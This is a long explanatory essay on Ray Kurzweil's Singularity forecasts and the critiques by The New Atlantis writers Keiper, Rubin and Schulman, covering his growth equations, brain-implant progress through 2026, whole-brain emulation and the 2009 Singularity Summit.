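# Adam Keiper, The New Atlantis and Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Predictions

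## Kurzweil's forecasts and the journal that disputed them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesizers before his forecasts made him better known. He predicts that by 2029 AI will reach human level, meaning that a machine will be able to do any intellectual task a person can, and that by about 2045 people will merge with machine intelligence. He calls this merger the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as a period when technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that it permanently transforms human life.

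The New Atlantis is an American journal about technology and its place in human life. Its writers have questioned ideas like Kurzweil's, and the hopes behind them, since its first issue, which included an essay on the subject by the bioethicist Leon Kass. Adam Keiper, one of the journal's editors, wrote part of that criticism. His colleagues Charles Rubin and Ari Schulman wrote much of the rest, including some texts that people now associate with Keiper.

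### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks most people expect the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten did. He holds that the pace of change increases, and he calls his explanation the law of accelerating returns.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use current computers to design the next ones. Better computers help them learn faster how to build even better ones, so each year's gain is proportional to the computing power they already have. Computing power therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year. In the second, computing attracts more investment as it gets cheaper, and that investment pays for more research. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005. If spending also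 grows exponentially, the growth rate of computing power rises too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

Kurzweil claims that exponential growth in computing continues through a succession of technologies, each taking over as the last reaches its limits. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. The obvious objection is that exponential growth stops, as it does when rabbits in Australia run out of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, and he expected Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to end by 2019.

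As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured as the computing speed that $1,000 bought. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The record is impressive, but it includes only four changes from one technology to the next and doesn't guarantee that a fifth will follow.

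The mathematics is short. Kurzweil's cleanest version is the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the velocity of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and each c is a constant. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

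V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is an ordinary exponential, where W₀ is the knowledge at the start:

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

The money loop adds N, the resources that people spend on computation, which grow exponentially on their own account:

N = c₃ e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

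In the last line W₀ is only a constant of scale. The exponent now contains an exponential, hence "double".

The 2001 essay has the same set-up, with W as a running total of V (or of N times V), but its algebra has an error at the end, which the appendix corrects. The essay's final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where the Cs are constants. The two exponents multiply, so the overall exponent grows only as t squared, and V grows faster than an exponential but much slower than the double exponential Kurzweil announced.

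The strength of the equations depends on the two assumptions. Kurzweil argues in his appendix that the first is conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. The second seems easier to challenge, because it implies that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. If the easy discoveries come first, growth slows, but the model has no term for this.

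### From a price to a date

To get a year out of this, Kurzweil estimates how much computation a brain performs, extends the price-performance curve, and reads off when $1,000 will buy that much. In 2001 he took 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

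S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, and 2023 is the date he printed in both the essay and the appendix. For all human brains together, which he counts as ten billion, he got 2049.

His estimate for the brain has changed a lot. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that models every neuron and connection in detail. In *About The Author*, a self-interview for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he said that he had derived 10¹⁴ in 2005 but raised it to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. In the book itself, he again estimated 10¹⁴. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said "about a trillion", or 10¹². The last column below gives the result of his formula for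 each estimate, rounded to the nearest year.

| Source | Calculations per second | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2024 (he gives 2023) |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, function only | 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, full detail | 10¹⁹ | 2032 |
| *About The Author*, 2012 book | 10¹⁴ | 2017 |
| Science Friday, 2024 | 10¹² | 2010 |

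The estimates differ by a factor of ten million and the dates by 22 years. Kurzweil sees this as a strength of the method. In 2001 he calculated that if neurons turned out to be a thousand times more complex than he supposed, the delay would be about nine years. That is reasonable as long as the curve holds, but it also makes the hardware date a poor guide to when a machine will think as well as a person. On the 2012 figure, $1,000 would have bought enough hardware more than a decade before 2029.

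Kurzweil updated the curve in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, writing that by 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the doubling time he gives.

This growth is enormous and has lasted a long time, but it is slower than he forecast. The formula above implies an increase of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times what he reports. The gap is approximate because the older and newer charts may not count quite the same machines. The second exponential seems to have disappeared. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but by his own numbers it lengthened from one year to sixteen months. On Science Friday he described the graph as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

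### 2029, 2045 and the copied mind

Kurzweil has always said that his forecast for 2029 depends on software as well as hardware. In his 2001 essay he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". To develop the software, he favored reverse engineering the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out what each region does, and writing programs that do the same. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers had modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions within two decades and to have working software by the mid-2020s.

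He also had an argument that the job is smaller than it looks. The genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the brain's initial design should fit into about 100 million bytes. That was roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. (Experience then adds vastly more, as he acknowledged.)

Kurzweil's measure of success is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. In 1999 he first gave 2029 as the date, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules Kurzweil describes as much harder than the usual ones.

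In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted his view of the hardware but that the software was "more controversial". The research group AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI, points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he shows knowledge of the brain growing fast in some sense, but never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. His argument therefore doesn't show that the knowledge and the hardware will arrive together. The 2001 essay also mentioned another route, training large neural networks and having them read the world's literature. By 2024 Kurzweil was crediting many-layered neural networks and cheap computing, rather than brain scans, with the most spectacular recent advances.

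Kurzweil derives the 2045 date separately in *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts has reconstructed his reasoning. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would then be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so adding 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, which is his estimate for all living human brains combined. He does not date the Singularity to that point, because he considers the expansion of intelligence not yet profound enough. He sets it at 2045 because he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, when the machines added each year would amount to a billion times all human intelligence.

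Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a trend line and on his judgment of how much computing power is enough. AI Impacts could find no reason why matching the computing power of the whole human race in the 2030s would not disrupt the world but exceeding it a billionfold would. At most, the group thought, the billionfold figure marks a time by which something disruptive should already have happened. The book's appendix also gives 2049 as the year when 10²⁶ calculations per second will be priced at $1,000, four years after the Singularity that depends on it.

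The critics also targeted mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which Kurzweil called downloading in 2001. A very fine scan would record every neuron and connection in a particular brain, along with the chemical state of each, and a computer would then simulate that brain. Researchers now call such a simulation whole-brain emulation. Kurzweil argued that the people doing it would have to understand how small groups of neurons work, but not fully how the whole brain produces thought, because they would be copying it.

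Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle of whether the copy would be the same person, and he left it unresolved. If someone scanned him in his sleep and started up the copy, it would remember growing up in Queens and insist that it was Ray Kurzweil. But the man in the bed would still be there, and would not agree to be disposed of. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time, his friends would notice nothing, and he would feel like himself at every stage. Yet by the end an artificial brain would have replaced the original, just as if they had made the copy first and destroyed the original afterwards.

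### The New Atlantis and *Futurisms*

The critics had three claims to dispute: human-level AI by 2029, mind uploading, and the Singularity in 2045. In 2009 the journal started a blog, *Futurisms*, for this and related subjects. Its lead authors were Rubin and Schulman. Rubin taught political science at Duquesne University, was a contributing editor of the journal, and was writing a book on the remaking of man. Schulman was a writer and software developer, and the journal's assistant editor. Earlier that year he had published "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers", which argues against a comparison that much of Kurzweil's case depends on. Keiper also wrote for the blog, and First Things, a journal of religion and public life, named all three when it recommended *Futurisms* that November.

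The opening post introduced Rubin and Schulman in the third person and otherwise used an editorial "we", so neither of them is likely to have written it. Keiper is an obvious candidate, but the wording does not show who wrote the post, so it is safest to credit it to The New Atlantis.

The post described the blog's subject as a family of "-isms", including Singularitarianism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Kurzweil defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. But in ordinary use, the word also implies welcoming the Singularity and wanting to help bring it about.

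The New Atlantis promised "civil skepticism" toward all of this, on two grounds. The first was technical, that the futurists' more extreme claims seemed to be based more on wishes than on any rigorous assessment of what is possible. The second, which the journal called more important, was that their hopes rested on a "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian" understanding of the human person and of political community.

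The journal regarded these people as a fringe that many readers would think silly or crazy, so it also had to explain why it was responding to them. It argued that their aims continued those of modern science since Bacon and Descartes, that fulfilling even a few of their wishes could disrupt human life, and that the pursuit does some harm whether or not it succeeds.

Evidence can in principle settle the technical doubt, because we can see in 2029 whether a machine has passed Kapor's test. The doubt about human nature is different, because someone could accept all of Kurzweil's dates and still think the result would be bad. Kurzweil answered this doubt in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that future civilization would remain human even when most of its intelligence was not biological, because seeking to go beyond its limits is what makes our species human. Rubin, Schulman and Keiper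 did not accept that account of what a human being is.

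## Two essays of 2006 on brain implants, mind uploading and inevitable progress

The Winter 2006 issue of The New Atlantis came out a few months after *The Singularity Is Near*. Two of its essays deal with hopes that Kurzweil shares, though neither reviews his book. In *The Age of Neuroelectronics*, Keiper (2006) surveyed research on brain-machine interfaces, devices that read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it. He never named Kurzweil, and his main example of a transhumanist was Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft software developer who had recently published *More Than Human*. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, Rubin (2006) reviewed four books, including Naam's, and mentioned Kurzweil once, as someone another of the authors had interviewed.

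### What implants could do in 2006

Most of Keiper's essay is a history of the field, much of which he clearly admires. More than 30,000 people already had "brain pacemakers", implants that send electrical pulses deep into the brain to calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. He reported that the implants work, but that nobody knows how.

Getting useful signals out of a brain was harder. Electrodes on the scalp pick up only the combined signals of many neurons. With a scalp system from the late 1980s, people could spell 2.3 characters per minute by watching letters flash on a screen. Electrodes inside the brain pick up individual neurons, but they require surgery. The most advanced such device was BrainGate, from John Donoghue's team at Brown University. It had 96 electrodes on an implant the size of an M&M, and two people had one. The first was Matthew Nagle, a quadriplegic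 since a knife attack, who received his in June 2004. The electrodes touched perhaps 50 to 150 neurons, and signals from about a dozen were enough for him to move a cursor, change the volume on a television, turn on lights, and open and close a simple robotic hand.

Animals had done more with brain implants. In 1999 Miguel Nicolelis and John Chapin trained thirsty rats to press a bar that moved a small robotic lever, which brought them water. The researchers found the pattern of brain activity just before each press, disconnected the bar, and let the pattern move the lever. Some rats discovered that they no longer had to press anything. The same group then got monkeys to move a jointed robotic arm, first with a joystick and later with brain signals alone. Andrew Schwartz in Pittsburgh trained a monkey to feed itself with such an arm, and the monkey corrected its aim when a researcher moved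 the food.

Keiper called these achievements breathtaking and then listed four obstacles to making them useful for patients:

- Implant design was still changing. He expected more electrodes and wireless transmission, and new problems with them, such as heat.
- Most implants worked poorly after a few months in a real brain, although a few animals had given good signals for more than five years.
- Researchers disagreed about which parts of the brain to record from, and their methods for decoding the signals needed much work.
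- Standard procedures did not exist yet, and regulators would raise questions about safety and consent.

So he judged that in 2006 such implants made sense only for some patients with locked-in syndrome, who are alert but almost completely paralyzed. Anyone who could still move one finger would have more control over the world than an interface could offer, and he expected this to remain true for years.

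He was gloomier about artificial limbs. A human arm can move in seven independent ways and a hand in twenty-two, and he found it hard to see how any successor to these interfaces could ever carry that much information, though he allowed that a computer in the hand could manage the details of a grip. But he thought it a "sure bet" that some paralyzed people would regain crude control of their own arms and hands, because electrical stimulation of the muscles already worked and researchers had begun to connect it to brain signals.

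### From implants to a theory of the person

Keiper discusses uploading only briefly, at the end of a list of transhumanist hopes that also includes sending thoughts from brain to brain and deleting unwanted memories. He judges the list as a whole, arguing that the transhumanist future needs science so far beyond the present that predicting whether it is plausible is "a fool's errand".

Keiper is declining to predict whether uploading will work, though people may remember this as a prediction that it will fail. His position, if taken seriously, counts against a confident skeptic as much as against Kurzweil. But it doesn't answer Kurzweil's claim that the law of accelerating returns lets him forecast science that doesn't exist yet, because Keiper's essay does not examine that law.

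Keiper worried about the period in between, when surgery is safe enough and implants are good enough for healthy people to want them. He had some evidence that the line between treatment and enhancement would blur. One woman whose implant had four contacts told her doctor that she preferred contact two for ordinary days at home and contact four for parties, because contact four made her more articulate. A company that sold a nerve stimulator for depression was hiring hundreds of salespeople. Naam looked forward to couples sharing each other's sensations during sex and people broadcasting their inner states to a thousand strangers. Keiper called these "shallow, solipsistic aspirations". The same two adjectives appear three years later in the opening post of *Futurisms*, which slightly strengthens the case that he wrote it, though a colleague could easily have borrowed them.

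Finally, Keiper argued that we are "neither machines nor ghosts, but psychophysical unities", and that no machine seems likely to duplicate or surpass us. He predicted that advances in implants would tempt us to conclude instead that the brain is a computer and our identity is software.

The argument combines a technical claim that implants are crude and uploading is remote, a moral claim that enhancement is the nearer danger, and a philosophical claim that a person is not software. How consistent are these claims with one another?

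The technical claim gives some support to the moral one, since it makes sense to worry first about what will arrive first, but it supports only that order of priority. Keiper's dislike of Naam's future has nothing to do with how hard it would be to achieve, and he would presumably dislike it just as much if it were already available. His worry about enhancement depends on the technology improving a lot. He was willing to forecast that far, and it isn't obvious why forecasting slightly further would be a fool's errand.

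The other two claims barely support the philosophical one. The fact that nobody could upload a person in 2006 is no evidence about whether uploading is possible in principle. If anything, some of the essay's best stories favor the other side. In the 1960s the Yale neuroscientist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head whenever a current passed through his brain. When asked what he was doing, the patient said he was looking for his slippers, or had heard a noise. Delgado concluded that the self is a myth. Keiper reported this and remarked that one might wonder what it suggests about free will, but didn't pursue the question. The case doesn't prove Delgado right, because someone who thinks of mind and body as a unity should expect a current in the brain to affect the mind. But it isn't evidence for Keiper either. And when he wrote that no machine seems likely to duplicate us, he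 was making the sort of long-range prediction he had warned against a page earlier.

The natural opponent here is a functionalist, who holds that what makes something a pain, a belief or a memory is what causes it and what other mental states and behavior it leads to. On this view, any material with the right organization can have a mind, so a computer that reproduced the organization of a brain in enough detail would have one. Pointing out that people are embodied doesn't answer the functionalist, who agrees that a mind needs something physical to run on but denies that it has to be flesh.

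The functionalist could even take her example from Keiper. He described Theodore Berger's attempt at the University of Southern California to build a chip that would do the work of the hippocampus, a brain region critical for forming long-term memories. Keiper wasn't sure it would work, but he raised no objection in principle to an artificial part. If one such part is acceptable, she could ask which later replacement would end the person, which is Kurzweil's neuron-by-neuron puzzle again. Keiper did distinguish between machines that serve specific functions and the thinking being as a whole, but this distinction only states the disagreement and gives her no reason to change her mind.

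A better reply, which Keiper didn't make, is that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, so a simulation of a brain need not think. A functionalist will answer that thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain, because a simulated addition really is an addition. The dispute is then over which comparison is right, above all for conscious experience, and implants can't settle it. Even if the functionalist is right and the copy has a mind, that doesn't establish that it is the same person who was scanned, which people also want from uploading.

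### Rubin on the Curve

Rubin began with a joke that is also his thesis, that invention has become the mother of necessity. Enthusiasts say that new technology will completely re-engineer human life and that nobody can prevent this, short of some destructive backlash. They cheerfully accept that something better will replace mankind, and Rubin called this way of talking the "rhetoric of extinction".

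Joel Garreau, a Washington Post reporter, was impressed by what he called "The Curve", the apparently exponential growth in the power of information technology, which might lead to similar growth elsewhere. In *Radical Evolution*, he described three futures. In "Heaven" the technologies change everything for the better, and in "Hell" they bring disaster. In "Prevail" technology does not determine the future, and people still choose what to develop.

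Rubin objected to treating the Curve as destiny, though he did not dispute the Curve itself. He pointed out that the twentieth century was full of "historical inevitabilities that weren't", as well as inventions that had unexpected drawbacks or never fulfilled their utopian promise. He named no examples, so this is more a general caution than an argument from specific cases.

Rubin's caution does little to weaken Kurzweil's claim that computing will keep getting cheaper. Kurzweil has a long price record and a proposed mechanism, and a failed prophecy about politics doesn't refute either. The caution has force against the further step from what machines can do to what people will do with them, because falling prices don't show whether people will want to merge with machines or whether governments will let them.

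Rubin also noticed a tension in the transhumanist case. Each person is supposed to be free to accept or refuse any enhancement, yet society supposedly has no choice about developing it, because if "we" don't, somebody else will. He was right about the tension, but he moved too quickly past the argument that others would develop it anyway.

Competition can push people into things none of them would have chosen, so pointing this out is more than rhetoric. Someone who wants to keep the choice open has to explain how rivals could agree to hold back, and Rubin did not explain this.

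Rubin's other objection, which doesn't depend on any forecast, was to Garreau's scheme, in which Heaven follows if the technologies work and Hell follows if they fail or escape control. Rubin replied that success could be hellish too, and that it is folly to expect the best if everybody gets what he wants. Naam praised the idea of changing one's mood at the touch of a button, and Rubin asked what a pimp might do with an implant that switches sexual desire on and off, or an army with one that induces rage. When James Hughes, the author of *Citizen Cyborg*, imagined artificial consciences with a choice of moral settings, Rubin noted that the choices did not include "Death Camp Guard".

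This is the stronger half of the review, and it becomes more pressing if Kurzweil's dates are right. But Rubin overreached when he concluded that only power would govern relations between enhanced people. That follows only if they have given up all common rules, and by Rubin's own account, Hughes wanted government to regulate enhancement.

Rubin also offered a way to draw the line that worried Keiper. Transhumanists usually begin with the sick and disabled, and so they assume a norm of health. Michael Chorost, whose memoir *Rebuilt* was the fourth book, was delighted that a cochlear implant brought his hearing closer to normal, and didn't complain that he couldn't hear dog whistles. Rubin suggested that if we can use a norm to decide when to use a technology, we could also use it to decide when to refuse one. That may be so, but vaccines give healthy people a resistance they would otherwise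 lack, and few would refuse them on that ground.

### Implants and brain maps in 2026

Keiper made his technical judgments twenty years ago, and their record is mixed. The number of patients is still small. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people who received implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has since added more than 30, according to Silverman's November 2026 Newsweek report, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

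The best result concerns speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He joined the successor to the BrainGate trial in 2023, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model turns the sounds into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, more than a hundred times the speed of the spelling system Keiper described.

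The man judged 53% of his sentences completely right at once, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct. Accuracy on set sentences passed 99%. In the periodic tests, he reached that level at about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. Mouthing the words silently was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but less accurate, at 96.5%. He also moved a cursor with signals from the same electrodes. So decoding, Keiper's third obstacle, has largely been overcome for this one patient, and for writing, at least, it is no longer clear that a single working finger would serve him better.

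Implants also last longer now. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* draws on recordings from a Pittsburgh participant up to nine years after his surgery. Xing and colleagues report that a Utrecht patient used a different kind of implant, placed on the surface of the brain, at home for almost seven years. It eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault. They also describe electrodes that surgeons removed from three people after roughly three to six years, with some material damage in every case.

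Implant design has advanced more slowly than Keiper expected. He thought researchers would test implants with thousands of electrodes within a few years, but the speech system has 256 and still needs a wired connection through the skin. Helpers spend about 20 minutes a day setting it up. Neuralink's implant, by contrast, is wireless.

Regulatory approval took two decades. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that China approved the first commercial brain implant of its kind in March 2026, after tests on 32 patients. The implant sits on the brain's protective outer layer and drives a robotic glove. Its first commercial recipient, in July, was a patient in Shanghai whose spine was injured ten years earlier. In the United States, Silverman notes, Neuralink has permission to run a pivotal trial, a later stage of testing, but not to sell its implant.

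The safety record is encouraging but limited. In 14 BrainGate participants, Xing and colleagues found reports of 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half were skin problems around the incision or connector. Such small groups can't establish that long-term use is safe.

Keiper won his sure bet. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, describes a man paralyzed from the neck down who could reach, grasp and feed himself after surgeons put electrodes in his motor cortex and arm, with a motorized support carrying the arm's weight. According to *420亿估值背后* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, Neuralink showed a participant steering a wheelchair by thought in July 2026. The company is also studying control of a robotic arm. None of this approaches the dexterity of a natural hand, so Keiper's doubt about artificial limbs stands for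 now.

The age of enhancement that he feared has not arrived. These trials and the Chinese approval are for people with severe paralysis. But the journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, as well as wanting to use a computer again and help others.

Whole-brain emulation is much further from use. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and simulating the result. Mapping has produced the most visible milestone, a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Januszewski and Jain presented it in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The map includes all 166,000 neurons, according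 to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Kurzweil puts the human brain at 100 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many.

Researchers are also mapping parts of mammal brains, including the mouse's. But Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* stresses that understanding how a brain works takes far more than mapping its connections. Kurzweil's own proposal for uploading also requires much more than a map of these connections.

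## The blog's reports from the 2009 Singularity Summit

In October 2009 Schulman went to New York to cover the Singularity Summit for *Futurisms*. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence held this conference every year, and Kurzweil was its star. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, written for Forbes, that more than 800 people attended and that a weekend ticket cost $498. Schulman posted during the talks, so his reports are quick impressions. They are mostly unsympathetic, though he praised some of the speakers, above all the philosopher David Chalmers.

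Kurzweil spoke at the end of the first day, October 3, and again on October 4. In July, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) had advertised his first talk as being about the "ubiquity and predictability" of exponential growth in information technology. Instead, he walked on with a pad of paper and responded to the day's other speakers.

### Copying a brain and understanding it

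The New Atlantis (2009) published Schulman's account of the first talk under the title *He walks among us*. Chalmers had discussed whole-brain emulation, and Kurzweil replied that nobody plans just to emulate a brain and call that AI. He said the engineering will allow us to understand intelligence. Schulman complained that Kurzweil and his followers often say this without explaining how it will happen, and asked why copying something at a very low level should reveal its higher-level structure.

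Earlier that year, Schulman (2009) had explained his doubts in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, using the example of alphabetizing a shelf of books. One method is to find the first title in the alphabet, swap it into first place, and repeat with the books that remain. A computer can't work with titles or shelves directly, so a programmer has to turn letters into numbers and break each step into many tiny ones, such as comparing the numbers in two memory slots. Someone who has never seen the shelf and gets only the list of tiny steps can carry them out perfectly without knowing what they are for. Even if he guesses that he is sorting something, he may not be able to tell whether it is books, names or addresses.

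The list of steps fully accounts for what the computer does, but it doesn't show the ideas behind the program. Schulman thought a low-level copy of a brain would have the same defect. Conscious Entities' *On the level about computers and minds* (2009) says that, in his view, "the game is already lost" at such low levels, even if the simulation runs.

The example shows that a copy doesn't guarantee understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is unlikely. The owner of a working emulation would have much more than a list of steps. She could record every simulated neuron, switch off a region, or run the same moment twice with one small change, which nobody can do with a living brain. These experiments would require a human brain simulation, which the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes as "likely a few decades away".

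Schulman's objection also has more force against copying a whole brain first and studying it afterwards than against the reverse engineering that Kurzweil favored, which requires a good deal of understanding along the way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford, has a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". Anders Sandberg presented a roadmap at the Summit, and Schulman wrote that it seemed mostly a hodgepodge, though he admitted he was distracted while setting up to blog.

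*Futurisms* returned to the subject on December 30 with a post called "An Ideal Model for Whole-Brain Emulation". The New Atlantis includes it in a list of selected posts without naming its author. The subject suggests that Schulman wrote it, but not strongly enough to credit him.

His essay also questions whether a copy made at the level of neurons would work. Engineers build computers in layers, and they can explain everything that happens in one layer without mentioning the others. Someone using a web browser doesn't need to know about transistors. Programmers call such a layer a black box, because anything with the same inputs and outputs can replace it.

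Scientists divide the brain into psychology, biology and chemistry because that helps them study it, not because anyone designed it that way, and a complete account of its chemistry also needs physics. Chemical and structural changes in the brain affect the mind, and the mind in turn changes the brain. Schulman concluded that the mind is a "tangled hierarchy", and that Kurzweil was wrong to treat a person as a pattern that can be separated from its material.

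The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a patient's neurons, one at a time, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He found it astonishing to suppose that the patient would keep talking normally but gradually stop meaning anything by it. Schulman agreed, provided that neurons are black boxes. If they aren't, he wrote, the operation is a slow death. No designer can supply the specification of a neuron, so researchers have to infer it from observation and can never be sure that it is complete.

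On how accurate the copy would have to be, Schulman asked what would happen to a computer whose processor was right 99.9% of the time. It would make a million errors in a billion instructions. But the comparison is odd in an essay arguing that minds are not like computers. One wrong instruction can crash a program, whereas people lose neurons throughout their lives and remain themselves. An approximate copy might therefore be good enough, although nobody knows how approximate it could be.

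Kurzweil replied, according to Schulman, that the right level of simulation is a minor detail. If the simulation has to go below the neuron, the project would take a decade or two longer, until scanners and computers are powerful enough. He used the same argument for his estimates of the brain's computing power, and it works as long as each lower level multiplies the computing power required by a manageable factor.

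Schulman suggested that the search might end at the quantum level. The argument could fail there, because the computing power needed to simulate a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer roughly doubles with every particle added, so each doubling on Kurzweil's curve would add one more particle to the simulation. However, few neuroscientists believe thought depends on quantum effects. Kurzweil said at the Summit that he didn't think brain processes involve them, but then wondered aloud whether consciousness might need them. Schulman reasonably asked how they could matter to consciousness but not to the brain.

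Schulman also objected to Kurzweil's measure of success, the Turing test. He read the test as an admission that we can never directly verify another being's consciousness. He considered conversation good evidence of thought, but not what thinking consists of.

Yet Schulman didn't side with the philosopher John Searle, whose "Chinese room" is the best-known argument that computers can't think. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. Because the man understands nothing, Searle concluded that a computer following a program understands nothing either. Defenders of AI reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Schulman agreed with Searle that they merely assert this, and with Kurzweil that Searle merely asserts the opposite. He added that showing that one program lacks understanding doesn't show that every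 possible program must.

Schulman saw the history of AI as a retreat to lower and lower levels. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by imitating human reasoning. By the late 1970s researchers were finding that they couldn't write down rules for recognizing an object or following a children's story. They turned to general methods that find patterns in large amounts of data, and some enthusiasts later turned to copying the brain. Schulman warned that if we get AI this way, without understanding intelligence, "we will have no idea how to control it". He also thought we wouldn't be able to improve it or apply it to anything useful.

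Schulman was wrong that AI would be useless if people didn't understand how it worked. Nobody can fully explain how today's language models work, yet companies keep improving them and people use them for all kinds of work. They can also discuss children's stories, which Schulman described in 2009 as still too difficult for computers. These models are trained on text rather than copied from brains, but they are still a fair test of his claim. His worry about control has held up better, since developers still can't guarantee how these systems will behave.

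### Kurzweil's answers to his critics

Kurzweil's second talk was about critics of the Singularity. In The New Atlantis' *Kurzweil and his critics* (2009), Schulman reports that Kurzweil began with people who say computers can't do one thing or another, and listed things critics had once ruled out that computers now do. Schulman called the point important and agreed that this kind of argument is weak and "has been proven wrong many times before".

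The concession also weakens part of his own essay, where he argued that the longer AI researchers fail to describe the mind as a procedure, the more confident we should be that it can't be done. This is more careful than saying "computers can't do this", because he treats the question as open and empirical. But he too infers a limit from what researchers have not yet managed, and Kurzweil's list is a reason to be wary of that inference.

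Kurzweil also said that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they know how it works, as had already happened with genome sequencing. Schulman thought this was fair, but wondered whether the Singularity would then seem mundane too. If so, the people who long for it would be disappointed, but that would be no reason to think it won't happen.

Schulman's main complaint was that Kurzweil was "picking really low-hanging fruit", correcting common misconceptions while ignoring the smartest critics. He didn't name those critics in the post. The previous day's talk partly supports him, because Kurzweil had disagreed with much of what Chalmers said and, in Schulman's view, handled it badly. But the complaint is fairer as a criticism of the talk than of Kurzweil's work as a whole. Kurzweil's 2005 book responds to Searle, and Schulman had accepted one of its replies.

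Kurzweil then argued against relinquishment, the proposal to give up technologies that might prove too dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy had made the idea famous in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which he wrote after meeting Kurzweil. According to Schulman's report for The New Atlantis, Kurzweil gave three reasons against it:

- People would lose the great benefits of these technologies.
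- Only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban.
- The work would continue underground.

Kurzweil attributed the last two points to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Schulman replied only that he should read the book again. The joke is a little unfair, because the novel's world government does suppress research, though it also uses technology to keep everyone docile.

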